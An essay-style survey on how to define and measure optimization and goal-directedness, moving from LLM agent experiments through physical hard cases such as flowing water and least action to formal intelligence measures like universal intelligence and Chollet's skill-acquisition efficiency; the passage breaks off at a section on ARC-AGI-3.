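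In one task used by Everitt and colleagues, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high, and each measurement has a typical error of 10%, so a careful builder would measure every block several times. In a separate test, the model only has to estimate the height of one block. The researchers use its errors on that test to simulate which blocks it would choose if it measured just as carefully when building the tower. If random towers average 15 cm, the simulated ones 17 cm and the model's real ones 16.5 cm, its goal-directedness is (16.5 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.75.

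They ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, 30 times on each task. None clearly made full use of its abilities on this task or on a longer one that also required measuring. All took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only one step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and continued without doing so. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results, but not to the level its abilities allowed.

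The ratio depends on the separate test bringing out the model's full ability, so a model that is equally careless in both tests will look fully goal-directed. The ratio also covers only the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues point out that training may have taught the models to keep answers short, which would conflict with measuring a block ten times.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, had goals that nobody had given it. They had the model walk through grids to a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door and left the key, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were toward the key. In grids with two equally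 short routes and a useless key on one of them, it picked up the key in 67% of runs and reached the goal slightly less often than in the same grids without a key (71% against 76%).

An observer might infer from this that the model has a weak goal of collecting keys. Arghal and colleagues suggest that it learned to associate keys with progress in games. Both accounts fit these runs, and an observer could distinguish them only in a setting where keys had no such association.

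The same experiments also examined whether the model's wrong moves came from mistaken beliefs about the grid. Arghal and colleagues trained a small network to decode a map of the grid from the model's internal activity. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. The researchers interpret many of the errors as the result of inaccurate information about the grid, not of pursuing a different goal.

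I would treat that figure with caution. In an open grid, two of the four moves often bring the model closer to the goal, so even an inaccurate map would make some errors look rational by chance. The maps accounted for more of the model's moves when the researchers allowed several possible positions for the model and the goal, but each extra position also gives a move another chance to count as right. An observer with enough freedom to choose the model's beliefs can make any move rational, just as the function u makes any result optimal.

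Arghal and colleagues also cite two theoretical results. Amin and Singh (2016) showed that behavioral experiments can in principle identify a system's goal if the system optimizes perfectly, sees everything and generalizes perfectly, and if the observer can design the system's environments. Bellot and colleagues (2025) proved that inferring goals from behavior has strict limits when the system's internal model of the world differs from the real world, or when conditions change.

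Even a goal that predicts new behavior of one kind very well may not predict behavior of another kind. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked seven language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another, and fitted a utility function to each model's choices. The functions predicted 94.4% of the choices not used in the fitting. By the message-length criterion, a function this accurate would greatly shorten the description of a model's choices, if there were enough choices to offset the length of the function itself.

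Zhou and Ackerman then had the models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. They told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. Sometimes this was an outcome that the model had ranked in its top third, and sometimes one from its bottom third. Three other language models judged the entries in pairs without seeing the promised outcomes. For comparison, the experiment also varied other parts of the prompt:

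| First entry | Second entry | Share of wins for the first | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranked high | Outcome it ranked low | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Urged to make an effort | Not urged | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| Told it is "world-class" | Told it is "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Winning funds something harmful | No outcome mentioned | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The models could clearly write better or worse, and the judges could tell. But the outcomes the models had ranked highly made no detectable difference to the quality of their writing. The models may not have believed in the sponsor, although the harmful outcomes did affect their work. The fitted functions therefore describe how the models answer questions about outcomes, and an observer who took those functions to be the models' goals would have predicted their effort wrongly.

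Researchers can also look for evidence inside a model. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, gave a coding model, Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, programs to write in two to four steps. They found 122 attention heads (components that carry information from earlier parts of a text to later ones) whose combined output represents the next step. When they fed this output into a second run of the same model, it produced a description in plain English, such as "checking if a word is a palindrome". Another language model, which gave credit for partial matches, judged that over 90% of the descriptions fitted what the coding model went on to write, even when the output was taken three tokens (words or pieces of words) before the step began.

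To test whether the signal affects behavior, the researchers copied it from a Python program into an unfinished C++ program. When they took the signal at that early point, the model carried out the same step in C++, using different code, in about 87% of cases. This resembles the warehouse robot, which reached a different shelf each day for the same reason.

The prompt listed the steps, and Sen Sharma and colleagues found the heads by training on tasks whose goals they already knew. Their method therefore shows that a model can represent a short-term goal before acting on it. Showing that a model has a long-term goal nobody specified would be harder. They report that the same heads also give informative descriptions outside programming, including descriptions of a deliberately misaligned model's intentions. But blocking the 122 heads left the model's coding largely intact, and its performance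 fell sharply only when they blocked 250. An observer who watched only those 122 could miss a goal that the model also represents elsewhere.

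## Telling optimization from ordinary physical causation

Optimizers obey the laws of physics like everything else, so a test for optimization needs to exclude a falling stone. The message-length criterion can't do this by itself. Suppose somebody drops a round stone into each of 20 pits. Every pit has 1,024 marked squares, with the lowest in a different place each time. If the stone always comes to rest on the lowest square, attributing to it the goal of being as low as possible shortens the record of the drops as much as the warehouse robot's goal shortened the record of its stops. Each drop also scores ten bits if all squares are equally likely without an optimizer.

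In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky adds that an observer should describe a system as an optimizer only if no better description avoids mentioning optimization. The stone fails this condition because "things roll downhill until something stops them" picks out the same squares and also predicts that a ridge will stop the stone short of the lowest square.

He also says that optimization is the better explanation when people can disturb a system so much that they can't predict its steps in detail, but can still predict a narrow final result. For example, if the city closes a road on the way to the airport, the passenger knows even less about the route than before, but still expects to arrive.

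### A coin that always lands heads

Thirty heads in a row score 30 bits against a baseline of fair flips. Yudkowsky says we don't need to claim that such a coin wants to come up heads, because "the coin always comes up heads" is enough to describe it. An observer who finds a head on both sides of the coin can also explain why it always comes up heads.

But the coin seems to satisfy his rule. If somebody flips it harder, the observer can't say how many times it will turn, but she can still predict that it will land heads. So the rule also needs the condition that no better description exists.

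A conjuror who can make any ordinary coin land heads changes the movement of his wrist to suit a heavier coin or a higher throw. A two-headed coin lands heads however many times it turns, so nothing has to change to make up for a harder flip. Gerd Sommerhoff's older condition requires a response to change in just the way needed to reach the same goal, so it excludes the two-headed coin but not the conjuror.

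### Water running downhill

A river is harder to exclude because it seems to adapt. People can predict that the water will reach the sea, even though nobody can predict every eddy. If engineers build a dam, the water rises until it flows over or around it. One of Yudkowsky's early readers concluded that water flowing downhill is an optimization process. *Gwern is Wrong About Variational Principles* (2025) quotes and disputes a similar claim that a river "tries to find the optimal path" for minimizing its energy.

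A local rule explains the same behavior. Water moves to lower ground next to it, and where there is none, it collects until it spills over the lowest edge. Unlike the goal of reaching the sea, this rule predicts that a lake will form in a basin without an outlet. The rivers that feed the Great Salt Lake in Utah stop there, more than a kilometer above sea level, although the water could fall much farther if something lifted it over the rim.

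An observer could change the goal to "get lower wherever there is a way down from here". That goal is consistent with the water stopping in a lake, but it only restates the local rule that water flows downhill. A person who wanted to get the water to the sea would first carry it uphill in a bucket.

### A program that plays perfect checkers

Yudkowsky's further condition makes it harder to defend his view that the perfect checkers program is an optimizer. Anyone with a copy of the program can run it to predict every move, seemingly without needing to mention a goal.

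If a game-playing program searches ahead, its code has to rank a win above a draw and a draw above a loss to choose between moves. A mechanical description of the program therefore includes its goal, whereas the local rule for how water flows contains no reference to the sea.

A checkers program that plays perfectly by looking up each move in a table can be described without mentioning winning, by listing the whole table, but that list is enormous. The program can also be described almost completely in one sentence: "It always makes a move that keeps the best result it can force." This leaves open only which of several equally good moves it makes. Someone who knows the rules of checkers could build a suitable table from that sentence, given enough computing time. The goal-based description is therefore much shorter, although it may take far longer to use.

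Yudkowsky's rule applies directly for an observer who doesn't have a copy of the program. The opponent can disturb the game with any legal move, and an observer who can't predict the program's reply can still predict that it won't lose. One reader asked at what point between flowing water and firing neurons a process becomes simple and deterministic. The program differs from the water because the shortest adequate description of its behavior refers to the result. Determinism doesn't separate the two, since the program's moves may be as fixed as the water's path.

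### Entropy rising in a closed box

Suppose a box contains 100 gas molecules, all in the left half behind a partition. When somebody removes the partition, the molecules spread out. If a piston pushes them back to the left and then withdraws, they spread out again. The box therefore recovers from disturbance. Its entropy also rises each time the molecules spread out, meaning that more arrangements of them would look the same.

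It scores almost nothing, however, because nearly all arrangements are spread out. Suppose each molecule is equally likely to be in either half, and more even splits rank higher. A split at least as even as 60 to 40 has a probability of 96%, so reaching 60 to 40 scores 0.05 bits. A 50 to 50 split scores only 3.7 bits, and it doesn't last. An observer could get a huge score by using a baseline in which the partition stays in place, but that would measure the effect of removing the partition.

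In *The ground of optimization*, Flint makes the same point about the whole universe. Its most disordered states make up almost all of its possible states, so the target set is hardly smaller than the basin of attraction. He concludes that the universe isn't an optimizing system, or is at most an extremely weak one.

We can also describe the gas in the box simply without a goal, by saying that the molecules move about and end up in the most common kind of arrangement. If so, they should occasionally all return to the left half by chance, which "the gas wants to be spread out" gives us no reason to expect. For 100 molecules, the probability of this at any moment is about one in 10^30.

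Optimization can also occur in one part of a system while total entropy rises. Yudkowsky imagines a switch that will either save or destroy the world, and an observer who doesn't know how it is set. Forcing the switch to the safe setting removes one bit of uncertainty, and the second law of thermodynamics requires at least one bit of entropy to move elsewhere, such as into a photon of waste heat. People care about the switch and not the photon, so the world improves by their preferences even though total entropy does not fall. A reader asked whether another mind might see only the photon and conclude that a photon maximizer had hit the switch by accident.

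According to *Defining optimization*, physical systems are often ergodic, meaning their trajectories eventually spread through the available states. Such a system cannot stay in a small target set forever, so optimization may be a temporary property of a trajectory.

### The principle of least action

Physicists can calculate the path of a thrown ball one moment at a time, or they can pick it out by comparing whole paths. The second method uses a quantity called the action:

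S = ∫ (kinetic energy − potential energy) dt, from the start time to the end time

The start and end positions are fixed, and so are the two times. The actual path is one where the action is stationary, so that a very small change to the path has no first-order effect on it. To state this exactly, let x(t) be the path and η(t) any change that is zero at both ends. Then:

dS/dε = 0 at ε = 0, for the path x(t) + ε·η(t) and every choice of η

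For an object of mass m with potential energy V(x), integrating by parts gives

dS/dε = −∫ (m·x″ + V′(x))·η dt

This can be zero for every η only if m·x″ = −V′(x) at every moment. That equation is Newton's law that mass times acceleration equals force, so the two methods describe the same motion.

Take a 1 kg ball that somebody throws straight up and catches at the same height two seconds later. If gravity is 10 m/s², the ball rises 5 meters. The table compares its path with others that have the same shape and timing but different peaks:

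| Peak height in meters | Action in joule-seconds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 2.5 | −25.0 |
| 5 | −33.3 |
| 7.5 | −25.0 |
| 10 | 0 |

The actual path has the lowest action. Suppose an observer ranks paths with less action higher and treats all peak heights from 0 to 10 meters as equally likely. If she can measure the peak height to within 5 centimeters, the result has a probability of one in a hundred and scores 6.6 bits. Each halving of the measurement error adds one bit, so the exact path scores infinitely many bits.

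One of Yudkowsky's readers used this argument to ask whether the principle of least action is infinitely "intelligent". He compared it to playing chess against Kasparov. He couldn't predict how several bodies would move under each other's gravity, but when he saw their paths, each had a smaller action than the best path he could think of.

The idea that this principle gives nature a purpose is much older. In *Mathematizing Metaphysics*, Veldman (2023) notes that scholars have taken the principle as evidence that teleology, or explanation by purposes, survived in physics after the Scientific Revolution. Others argue that general philosophical attacks on teleology discredited this view. Veldman considers both accounts incomplete.

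#### Predicting the steps

Newton's law gives the ball's position at every moment. After half a second, for example, the ball is 3.75 meters up. Yudkowsky's rule requires that the observer can predict the result but not the steps, and here she can predict both.

This reply isn't decisive by itself, because the two methods are mathematically equivalent. *Gwern is Wrong About Variational Principles* quotes a passage which adds that treating the system as a whole is typically much easier than working forward step by step, so an observer could have good practical reasons to prefer the action.

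But the calculation with the action needs the ball's final position as an input, so it doesn't predict that the ball will return to the thrower's hand. If somebody knocks the ball sideways after one second, it lands elsewhere, and nothing corrects its course. The new path from the knock to the landing also has stationary action, but for a different end point. The comparison with Kasparov has the same problem. A chess player can predict that Kasparov will win without predicting his moves, but an observer can't predict where the bodies will end up without calculating their motion. I find this reply the most damaging because it removes the narrow result that Yudkowsky's rule requires.

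#### When the action is not a minimum

"Least action" is a misleading name, because the action only has to be stationary. Suppose a 1 kg weight on a spring swings back and forth once every two seconds. Over 1.5 seconds of this motion, adding a single slow bulge that peaks at 10 centimeters to the weight's path, with the end points fixed, lowers the action by 0.021 joule-seconds. Adding a faster wiggle of the same size, which moves first one way and then the other, raises it by 0.029 joule-seconds.

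The spring's actual path therefore neither minimizes nor maximizes the action. Larger slow bulges lower the action without limit, so no path has the least action. Among paths that differ only in the size of the slow bulge, the actual path has the highest action, so it ranks last and scores zero bits under the same ordering that seemed to give the ball an infinite score.

The weight's actual path minimizes the action only over short enough periods, which for this spring means less than one second. A principle that holds only over such short periods looks more like a local rule than the pursuit of a distant goal. The observer could instead rank paths by how close they come to making the action stationary. The actual path would then rank first, but only because this amounts to ranking paths by how well they obey Newton's law.

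#### Whether the ball had alternatives

The ball could not have taken the other paths in its table. A path that peaks at 2.5 meters and lasts two seconds, for example, would require gravity to be half as strong. Including impossible paths in the baseline inflates the score, as including the imaginary settings of dust did for the panel of switches.

If this reply requires only that physics allows one outcome, it could also rule out the checkers program, which may have only one possible move given its code and the position on the board. But an observer can replace the program with one that moves at random and leave the board, the rules and the opponent as they are. To find out what the ball would do without the principle of least action, she would have to remove the laws of motion, and then nothing would determine what the ball does. The reply therefore works as an objection to the baseline,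 but not as a claim that optimizers must be free to do otherwise.

### What the observer knows

Yudkowsky calls his condition epistemic, meaning that it concerns what an observer knows and can calculate more than it concerns the physical system. A sufficiently powerful mind might not need to think of humans as wanting anything, because it could model their brains like the moving parts of a machine. It could predict what the friend driving to the airport would do at each intersection as well as it could predict the motion of the stone in the pit.

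The best objection is that the friend would still get around a closed road, however well somebody understood his brain. A mind that calculated only the movement of particles could predict his arrival for each closure separately, but it would miss what those cases have in common unless it also grouped them by destination. Yudkowsky can accept this if he means his condition as a rule for which description observers should use, but the condition is much less convincing as an account of what makes the friend an optimizer.

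### Patterns that exist whether or not anyone sees them

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways to predict a system's behavior. From the physical stance, an observer applies the laws of physics to the system's parts. From the design stance, she assumes it will work as designed. From the intentional stance, she ascribes beliefs and desires to it and asks what it would be rational for the system to do. *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) describes an earlier, pragmatic version of his view, on which any object counts as an intentional system if assuming it is rational helps to predict its behavior.

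Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) gives this a more objective basis. He holds that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a complete list, whether or not anyone has found that description. His example is a picture of 900 black and white dots that form five black bars with random errors. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, an efficient code needs about 730 bits for the errors, so the bars are a real pattern if describing them takes fewer than 170 bits. If half the dots are wrong, the saving disappears.

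He then imagines a computer that plays chess against itself inside Conway's Game of Life. William Poundstone, whose book on the game Dennett cites, estimated that a self-reproducing machine containing a general-purpose computer would need about 10 trillion cells. A single rule determines the next state of every cell, so prediction from the physical stance is perfect. But an observer who recognizes the chess player can guess its next move from the position on its board, without following trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. The guess may be wrong, because the program may play badly or stray cells may break the machine.

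A system can follow physical law exactly and still contain a pattern that people can describe only in terms of a goal. An observer's stance determines whether they notice the pattern, but does not create it.

Dennett accepts that different observers can find different real patterns in the same data. One might use a simple pattern with many errors and another a complicated pattern with few, and both could win money by betting on what comes next. He argues that the same can happen with beliefs and desires. Two interpretations of a woman's behavior could be equally reliable over the long run but disagree about an important decision, and no deeper fact would show which described her real beliefs.

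A more serious objection here is that real patterns are too common. The motion of falling stones can also be described more briefly than by listing their positions, so compression doesn't show that a pattern involves a goal. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a "unity condition", under which intentional concepts are legitimate only when they unify otherwise disparate episodes. This would exclude thermostats, which, according to the commentary, Dennett's view wrongly includes.

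The condition fits most of the hard cases. Gravity acts on water in the same way whenever it runs downhill, so the goal unifies nothing that gravity doesn't. In Flint's example, somebody moves a sleeping dog a few inches, and it still finds its water bowl when it wakes up. If the dog walks around a chair one day and pushes open a door the next, the movements have little in common except that both lead to the water. But whether the movements are "otherwise disparate" again depends on which other descriptions are available. A complete theory of the dog's brain might unify them too, so Yudkowsky's point about a sufficiently powerful mind applies here as well.

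### A difference of degree in the system

Flint treats the difference as a property of the system itself and a matter of degree, as with the ball in the valley and the robot that guards it. He says people discover optimizing systems more than they design them, because the world already contains countless basins, large and small. He also says an optimizing system doesn't need a mind with a central intention, since most such systems have none.

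On this view, the stone in the pit is a very weak optimizing system. *Defining optimization* similarly counts simple systems that settle into a small set of states as optimizers. It calls these cases "boring", says that most attempts at a definition would include them, and reserves the word "agents" for a more interesting class.

The reviewer of Flint's essay objected that his definition groups very different things together. Bacteria would be optimizing for infection and a runaway greenhouse effect for higher temperatures, so epidemics and global warming would count as the same kind of danger as AI, although they require very different solutions. The reviewer thought the definition left out learning. Flint could reply that his three scales distinguish these systems, but an observer still has to decide how much weight to give each scale, because the system doesn't determine that.

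### Agency relative to a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, make such choices part of the definition. They write about agency, the capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal, and say that an observer can judge it only relative to a reference frame, which consists of four commitments:

- **The system's boundary.** A person using a stick can count as one system with it or as a separate system.
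- **The source of its actions.** A wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it is not the source of its movement, but a bird flapping its wings is. To decide such cases in general, the observer has to choose which causes to consider.
- **What counts as a meaningful goal.** A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can have the goal "set the temperature to 20 degrees", and a rock can have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock.
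- **What counts as adapting.** A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs adapts if any change in output counts. It doesn't if only a change in the rule counts.

Abel and colleagues conclude that the same system can have agency in one frame and lack it in another. This explains some disagreements about the hard cases. For example, a checkers program with a fixed table adapts to its opponent's moves in one frame but never adapts in another.

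Their argument shows that an observer has to make these choices, but not that all choices are equally good. Physicists also measure speed relative to a frame, but they have exact rules for converting speeds between frames, and they agree on whether two cars collide. Abel and colleagues offer no such rules. They say that they have yet to define frames mathematically and that it is unclear which principles for choosing a frame are defensible. Until somebody supplies such principles, we can't use frame-dependence to decide whether a rock, a thermostat or a robot has agency, which is the question they begin with. They suggest choosing frames by how well they predict or explain, which would bring their view close to Dennett's.

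### Verdicts on the hard cases

The table applies four criteria to the hard cases and, for comparison, to the friend driving to the airport. Recovery and retargetability have the meanings Flint gave them. The last column assumes an observer with ordinary human knowledge, but Yudkowsky's powerful mind might answer "no" in every row.

| Case | Improbability | Recovery | Retargetability | Shorter description with a goal |
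|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin that always lands heads | One bit per flip against a fair coin | Yes, from harder flips | No, it needs new faces | No, "always heads" is enough |
| Water running downhill | Low if the observer knows the terrain | Yes, unless a basin traps it | No, the land has to change shape | No, a local rule predicts more |
| Perfect checkers program | High against random moves | Yes, from any legal move by the opponent | Yes if it searches, no if it uses a fixed table | Yes |
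| Entropy rising in a closed box | Close to zero | Yes, but to a target that includes nearly every state | No | No |
| Ball or spring following stationary action | From zero to infinite, depending on the paths compared | No, a knock changes where it ends up | No | No, Newton's law needs no end point |
| Friend driving to the airport | High against random turns | Yes, he gets around closed roads | Yes, he needs only a new address | Yes |

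## From optimization power to intelligence

The perfect checkers program does well on most of the tests so far, but it can only play checkers, and a version that looks up each move in a table doesn't even have to search. A high score shows that a result was improbable, but not whether something intelligent produced it.

An easy task and a hard one can also earn the same score, as Ord argued with his example of ten million identical bits. A reader of *How to measure optimisation power* compared subtraction with a standard problem in logic. In the first task, a machine has to find the number that gives z when added to x. In the second, it has to decide which variables should be true to make a formula built from "and", "or" and "not" true. Suppose the missing number has 40 binary digits, and the formula has 40 variables and only one solution. A random guess has a 1 in 2^40 chance of being right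 in either task, so a correct answer scores 40 bits in both. But a pocket calculator can do the subtraction, while nobody knows a method that solves all such formulas quickly as they get longer.

### Efficiency and breadth

In *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization* (2008), Yudkowsky added the conditions that an intelligent system achieve its unlikely results with few resources and in many domains, including some new to it.

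Deep Blue does not meet the second condition. It examined hundreds of millions of moves per second and beat Kasparov, so its optimization power at chess was very high, but it never optimized anything else. Yudkowsky compares it to bees that build hives and beavers that build dams. Neither animal can do the other's work, but a person who watches both can build a dam with a honeycomb structure. If Kasparov had been free to win by any means, he could have kicked the computer off the table. A kick takes very little optimization, but Deep Blue had no model of kicks and no way to resist them.

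Natural selection has the opposite weakness. It can work through any chain of causes that affects reproduction, so it produced both the bee and the beaver, but it can test designs only on real organisms. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky argues that human engineers with 3.85 billion years and 10^44 experiments would produce far better designs than biology has. One reader thought he underrated evolution, which has also improved its own methods, for example through sexual reproduction and mutation rates that respond to stress, and was willing to call it a very alien form of intelligence.

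"Many domains" can't mean all domains, because the no-free-lunch theorems, which Yudkowsky cites, imply that no system can optimize well in every possible universe. He describes the human domain as fairly simple processes in orderly universes. An observer comparing two systems therefore has to choose the domains and decide how much each one counts.

### Wealth, a password and a sealed computer

Robin Hanson, an economist, asked how optimization power differs from wealth and power, which also let people achieve unlikely goals. Accounting for the resources people use gives a good answer in principle. If a billionaire and an engineer both get the same bridge built, but the engineer uses a tenth of the money and labor, she used her resources better. Only the resources people use should count, not everything they own, because having a million dollars she didn't spend wouldn't make the engineer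 less clever.

Giving everyone the same actions doesn't answer Hanson's objection. If the primitive actions are words and signatures, the billionaire and the engineer have the same actions, but only the billionaire's signature releases a billion dollars.

The village idiot with the password to a rich bank account is a harder case. Counting his login as one action instead of a series of keystrokes removes most of his optimization power score, but under the same rule Einstein would get no credit for anything he does by applying physics he already knows.

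Adjusting for resources works better, but the resource to count is the money, not the password. A reader of *Economic Definition of Intelligence* suggested that something is a resource if it can serve several goals and using it for one makes it unavailable for the others. The money fits this definition, but the password doesn't, because typing it doesn't use it up. To compare the two men fairly, we would give both of them the account and see what each does with it.

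The third objection concerns a brilliant AI that has sensors and electricity but no network connection, robot arm or contact with people. It can't steer anything, so it scores zero. Adjusting the score for resources used doesn't help, because zero stays zero. The objection can be met by assuming a common set of actions and asking what the AI would do with a keyboard and a screen. Intelligence then depends on what a system would achieve if it were connected to the world, just as a glass can be fragile without ever breaking.

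One of Yudkowsky's readers asked how anyone could tell an isolated Deep Blue from a heavy metal box. Another joked that a tree near his home was an excellent chess player but had no way to communicate. An observer can answer both by connecting a screen to the machine or the tree. A simple connection would show Deep Blue's moves, but a device that got good chess out of the tree would have to work out the moves itself.

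However, the common action set can't be too narrow. Yudkowsky wants a definition that allows for creative shortcuts, such as plucking the opponent's queen off the board. A test limited to legal chess moves would show that Deep Blue beat Kasparov, but not that Kasparov had options the machine couldn't understand.

### How to charge for resources

Yudkowsky first suggested dividing optimization power by the resources used. Hanson replied that this made little sense. Economists would use a production function, which gives the output for each combination of inputs, and ask how much the output changes when one input changes.

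*Economic Definition of Intelligence* concedes that dividing optimization power by resources used is naive. Yudkowsky imagines one mind that gets 40 bits of optimization from a trillion computing operations and another that gets 80 bits from two trillion. The two minds score equally by this measure, although the second is probably much better designed.

If making and testing a guess takes one operation, a trillion random guesses will typically find a solution worth about 40 bits, because a trillion is about 2^40. In that case, the first mind does no better than random guessing. Each doubling of the number of guesses adds only one bit, so random guessing would need about a trillion trillion tries to match the second mind, which gained 40 more bits.

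Yudkowsky was not convinced that production functions would do better. A factory's inputs and outputs have market prices, but those prices depend on somebody's judgment and can't be used to measure how intelligent the whole economy is. Many products of thought also have no obvious unit. If a writer draws on a thousand memories for one essay, it isn't clear how much she has used or made. He concluded that he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which one system ranks above another if it does better with the same resources.

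A partial ordering leaves many pairs unranked. One reader imagined a supercomputer that thinks at a third-grade level and a phone that thinks at a second-grade level with a thousandth of the resources. Dividing optimization power by resources ranks the phone higher, although most people would call the supercomputer more intelligent. The partial ordering doesn't rank the two until somebody runs both programs on the same hardware.

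### Exhaustive search with a deadline

A commenter on *How to measure optimisation power* complained that Yudkowsky's measure gives a perfect score to a "brain-dead algorithm", exhaustive search. Exhaustive search gets this score because it tries every possibility and picks the best, and the formula doesn't include the time this takes.

A defender of the measure replied that the formula scores the outcome a system actually achieves. Suppose somebody will smash an AI in a year unless it produces something. If it is still searching when the year ends, it has achieved nothing and scores zero. On this view, the measure already penalizes slow methods when time is limited.

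The critic largely accepted this but pointed out that exhaustive search then has no single score, because the score depends on how long the search runs. For example, a machine that tests a billion candidates per second in random order, and can output the best candidate found so far, would reach about 40 bits in ten minutes and 59 bits in ten years. The score of zero applies only to a machine that has to finish its search before it can act. The defender agreed that the score belongs to a particular system, with its hardware and power supply, and not to an algorithm in the abstract.

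A deadline accounts for the time a search uses but not for its other resources. A search that meets the deadline by running on a million computers scores as well as one that gets the same result on a laptop. An observer who cares about the difference still has to account for the computers separately.

### Three formal measures

Several researchers have tried to make efficiency or breadth exact. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined universal intelligence, which is mainly about breadth. François Chollet proposed skill-acquisition efficiency in 2019. Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, define search efficiency for living things. The measures differ in what they take as given:

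| Measure | Search space | What counts as better | Actions | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence | Rules for acting, tried in every computable environment | More reward from the environment | A fixed list of signals | None |
| Skill-acquisition efficiency | Programs a system could learn for a set of tasks | A higher score on each task | Responses the task accepts | Built-in knowledge and experience |
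| Search efficiency | States an organism or its parts could be in | Reaching a goal state | Physically possible steps | Time or energy |

#### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter's formula for an agent π is

Υ(π) = sum of 2^(−L(μ)) × V(π, μ) over all environments μ

An environment μ is a program that receives the agent's actions and sends back observations and rewards. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ, and the definition includes only environments where that total can't exceed 1. L(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program for μ. An environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long therefore counts 1,024 times as much as one whose shortest program is 20 bits long.

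Every agent faces the same environments with the same list of actions, so none starts with more resources or options than another. But the measure ignores how much computation an agent uses. The agent with the highest possible score would consider every computable environment before each move, which no real computer can do. The LessWrong Wiki relates the measure to efficient cross-domain optimization, but the formula only captures the "cross-domain" part.

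Nobody can calculate the exact score either, because no program can find L for every environment. L also depends on the reference machine, the computer or programming language that runs the programs. Suppose one environment rewards pulling the left lever and another rewards pulling the right. On one machine, their shortest programs take 5 and 15 bits, and on another the lengths are reversed. An agent that always pulls left scores 1/32 on these two environments with the first machine and 1/32,768 with the second. If an agent that always pulls right does equally well in every other environment, its total score is lower than the first agent's with the first machine and higher with the second.

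As with the warehouse robot's goal, the length of a translator limits how much two general-purpose machines can differ. But a 100-bit translator can still change an environment's weight by a factor of about 10^30. More observation doesn't reduce the effect here, because the weights are part of the definition.

#### Search efficiency

Robert Chis-Ciure, a consciousness researcher, and the biologist Michael Levin compare an organism with a blind search of the same problem:

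K = log₁₀ (expected cost of blind search / expected cost for the organism)

A K of 0 means the organism does no better than a random walk, and each additional unit multiplies its efficiency by ten. The random walk is subject to the same physical limits as the organism and uses the same resources per step.

For independent random tries, this formula also fixes Yudkowsky's division. A result of b bits takes 2^b tries on average, so K in bits is b minus the base-two logarithm of the number of tries the system's resources would have allowed. The mind that got 40 bits from a trillion operations has a K of about 0, and the one that got 80 bits from two trillion has a K of about 12, or 39 bits.

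The simpler of Chis-Ciure and Levin's two biological estimates concerns *Dictyostelium*, an amoeba that follows a chemical signal to food ten cell lengths (100 micrometers) away. They calculate from measurements of how amoebas wander that an undirected cell would take 15,000 to 20,000 seconds to reach the food. They use a figure of 100 seconds for a cell that follows the signal, which makes it 150 to 200 times as efficient and gives a K of about 2.2. A different standard formula for the random walk halves the undirected cell's time and lowers K to about 1.9.

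The 100-second travel time may be too short. Chis-Ciure and Levin also report that the cell pushes out a new foot about 3 micrometers long every 15 seconds. If the cell moved forward the full 3 micrometers with each foot, the trip would take 500 seconds and K would be about 1.5.

Their other estimate is far larger. Barium chloride destroys the heads of most flatworms within three days, but by day 37 the worms have grown new heads that tolerate it. The activity of about 2,700 genes changes in the new heads. Chis-Ciure and Levin assume that tolerance needs a change in ten of these genes, which allows about 5.6 × 10^27 combinations. They also assume that 100,000 stem cells each try one combination every 30 hours and never repeat one. Trying every combination would take 6 × 10^27 seconds, while the worm takes 3.2 million, so K is about 21.

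They call this estimate very conservative because other genes may be involved. But it also assumes that the worm needed a particular combination. If one combination in a million worked, K would fall to about 15, and if five genes were enough instead of ten, it would be about 9. The figure therefore depends much more on guesses about the problem than on the worm's observed behavior. Chis-Ciure and Levin accept that K is only as good as its blind baseline, and think it is a virtue that researchers have to state their assumptions to use the formula.

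K also doesn't depend on how a system reached its goal. An amoeba that drifted to the food on a current moving at one micrometer per second would have the same K of 2.2. Chis-Ciure and Levin define intelligence as reaching goals despite unforeseen obstacles, but the amoeba estimate doesn't include any obstacles.

#### Skill-acquisition efficiency

Chollet, an AI researcher, argues that skill at a task says little about intelligence, because programmers can supply the skill themselves or buy it with unlimited practice. In simplified form, his measure is

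intelligence = average over tasks of ( skill × generalization difficulty ) / ( priors + experience )

Skill is the score the system reaches. Generalization difficulty is how much the test differs from what the system has practiced. Priors are the relevant knowledge it started with, and experience is the relevant information it received while learning. Chollet defines the last three using the lengths of shortest programs, so his exact measure also depends on a reference machine, and nobody can calculate it.

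The formula explains why Deep Blue's victory was weak evidence of intelligence. Deep Blue's programmers supplied most of what it needed to know, and its matches tested it on the same game they had built it to play. The formula is close to Yudkowsky's other suggestion, to consider how much prior optimization went into a system, but it doesn't penalize a system for using more computation.

### ARC-AGI-3

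Chollet's ARC-AGI tests are an attempt to apply this idea. The third version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. A player has to find out what the controls do, infer the goal, and reach it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) treats the number of actions as a measure of how much experience a player needed.

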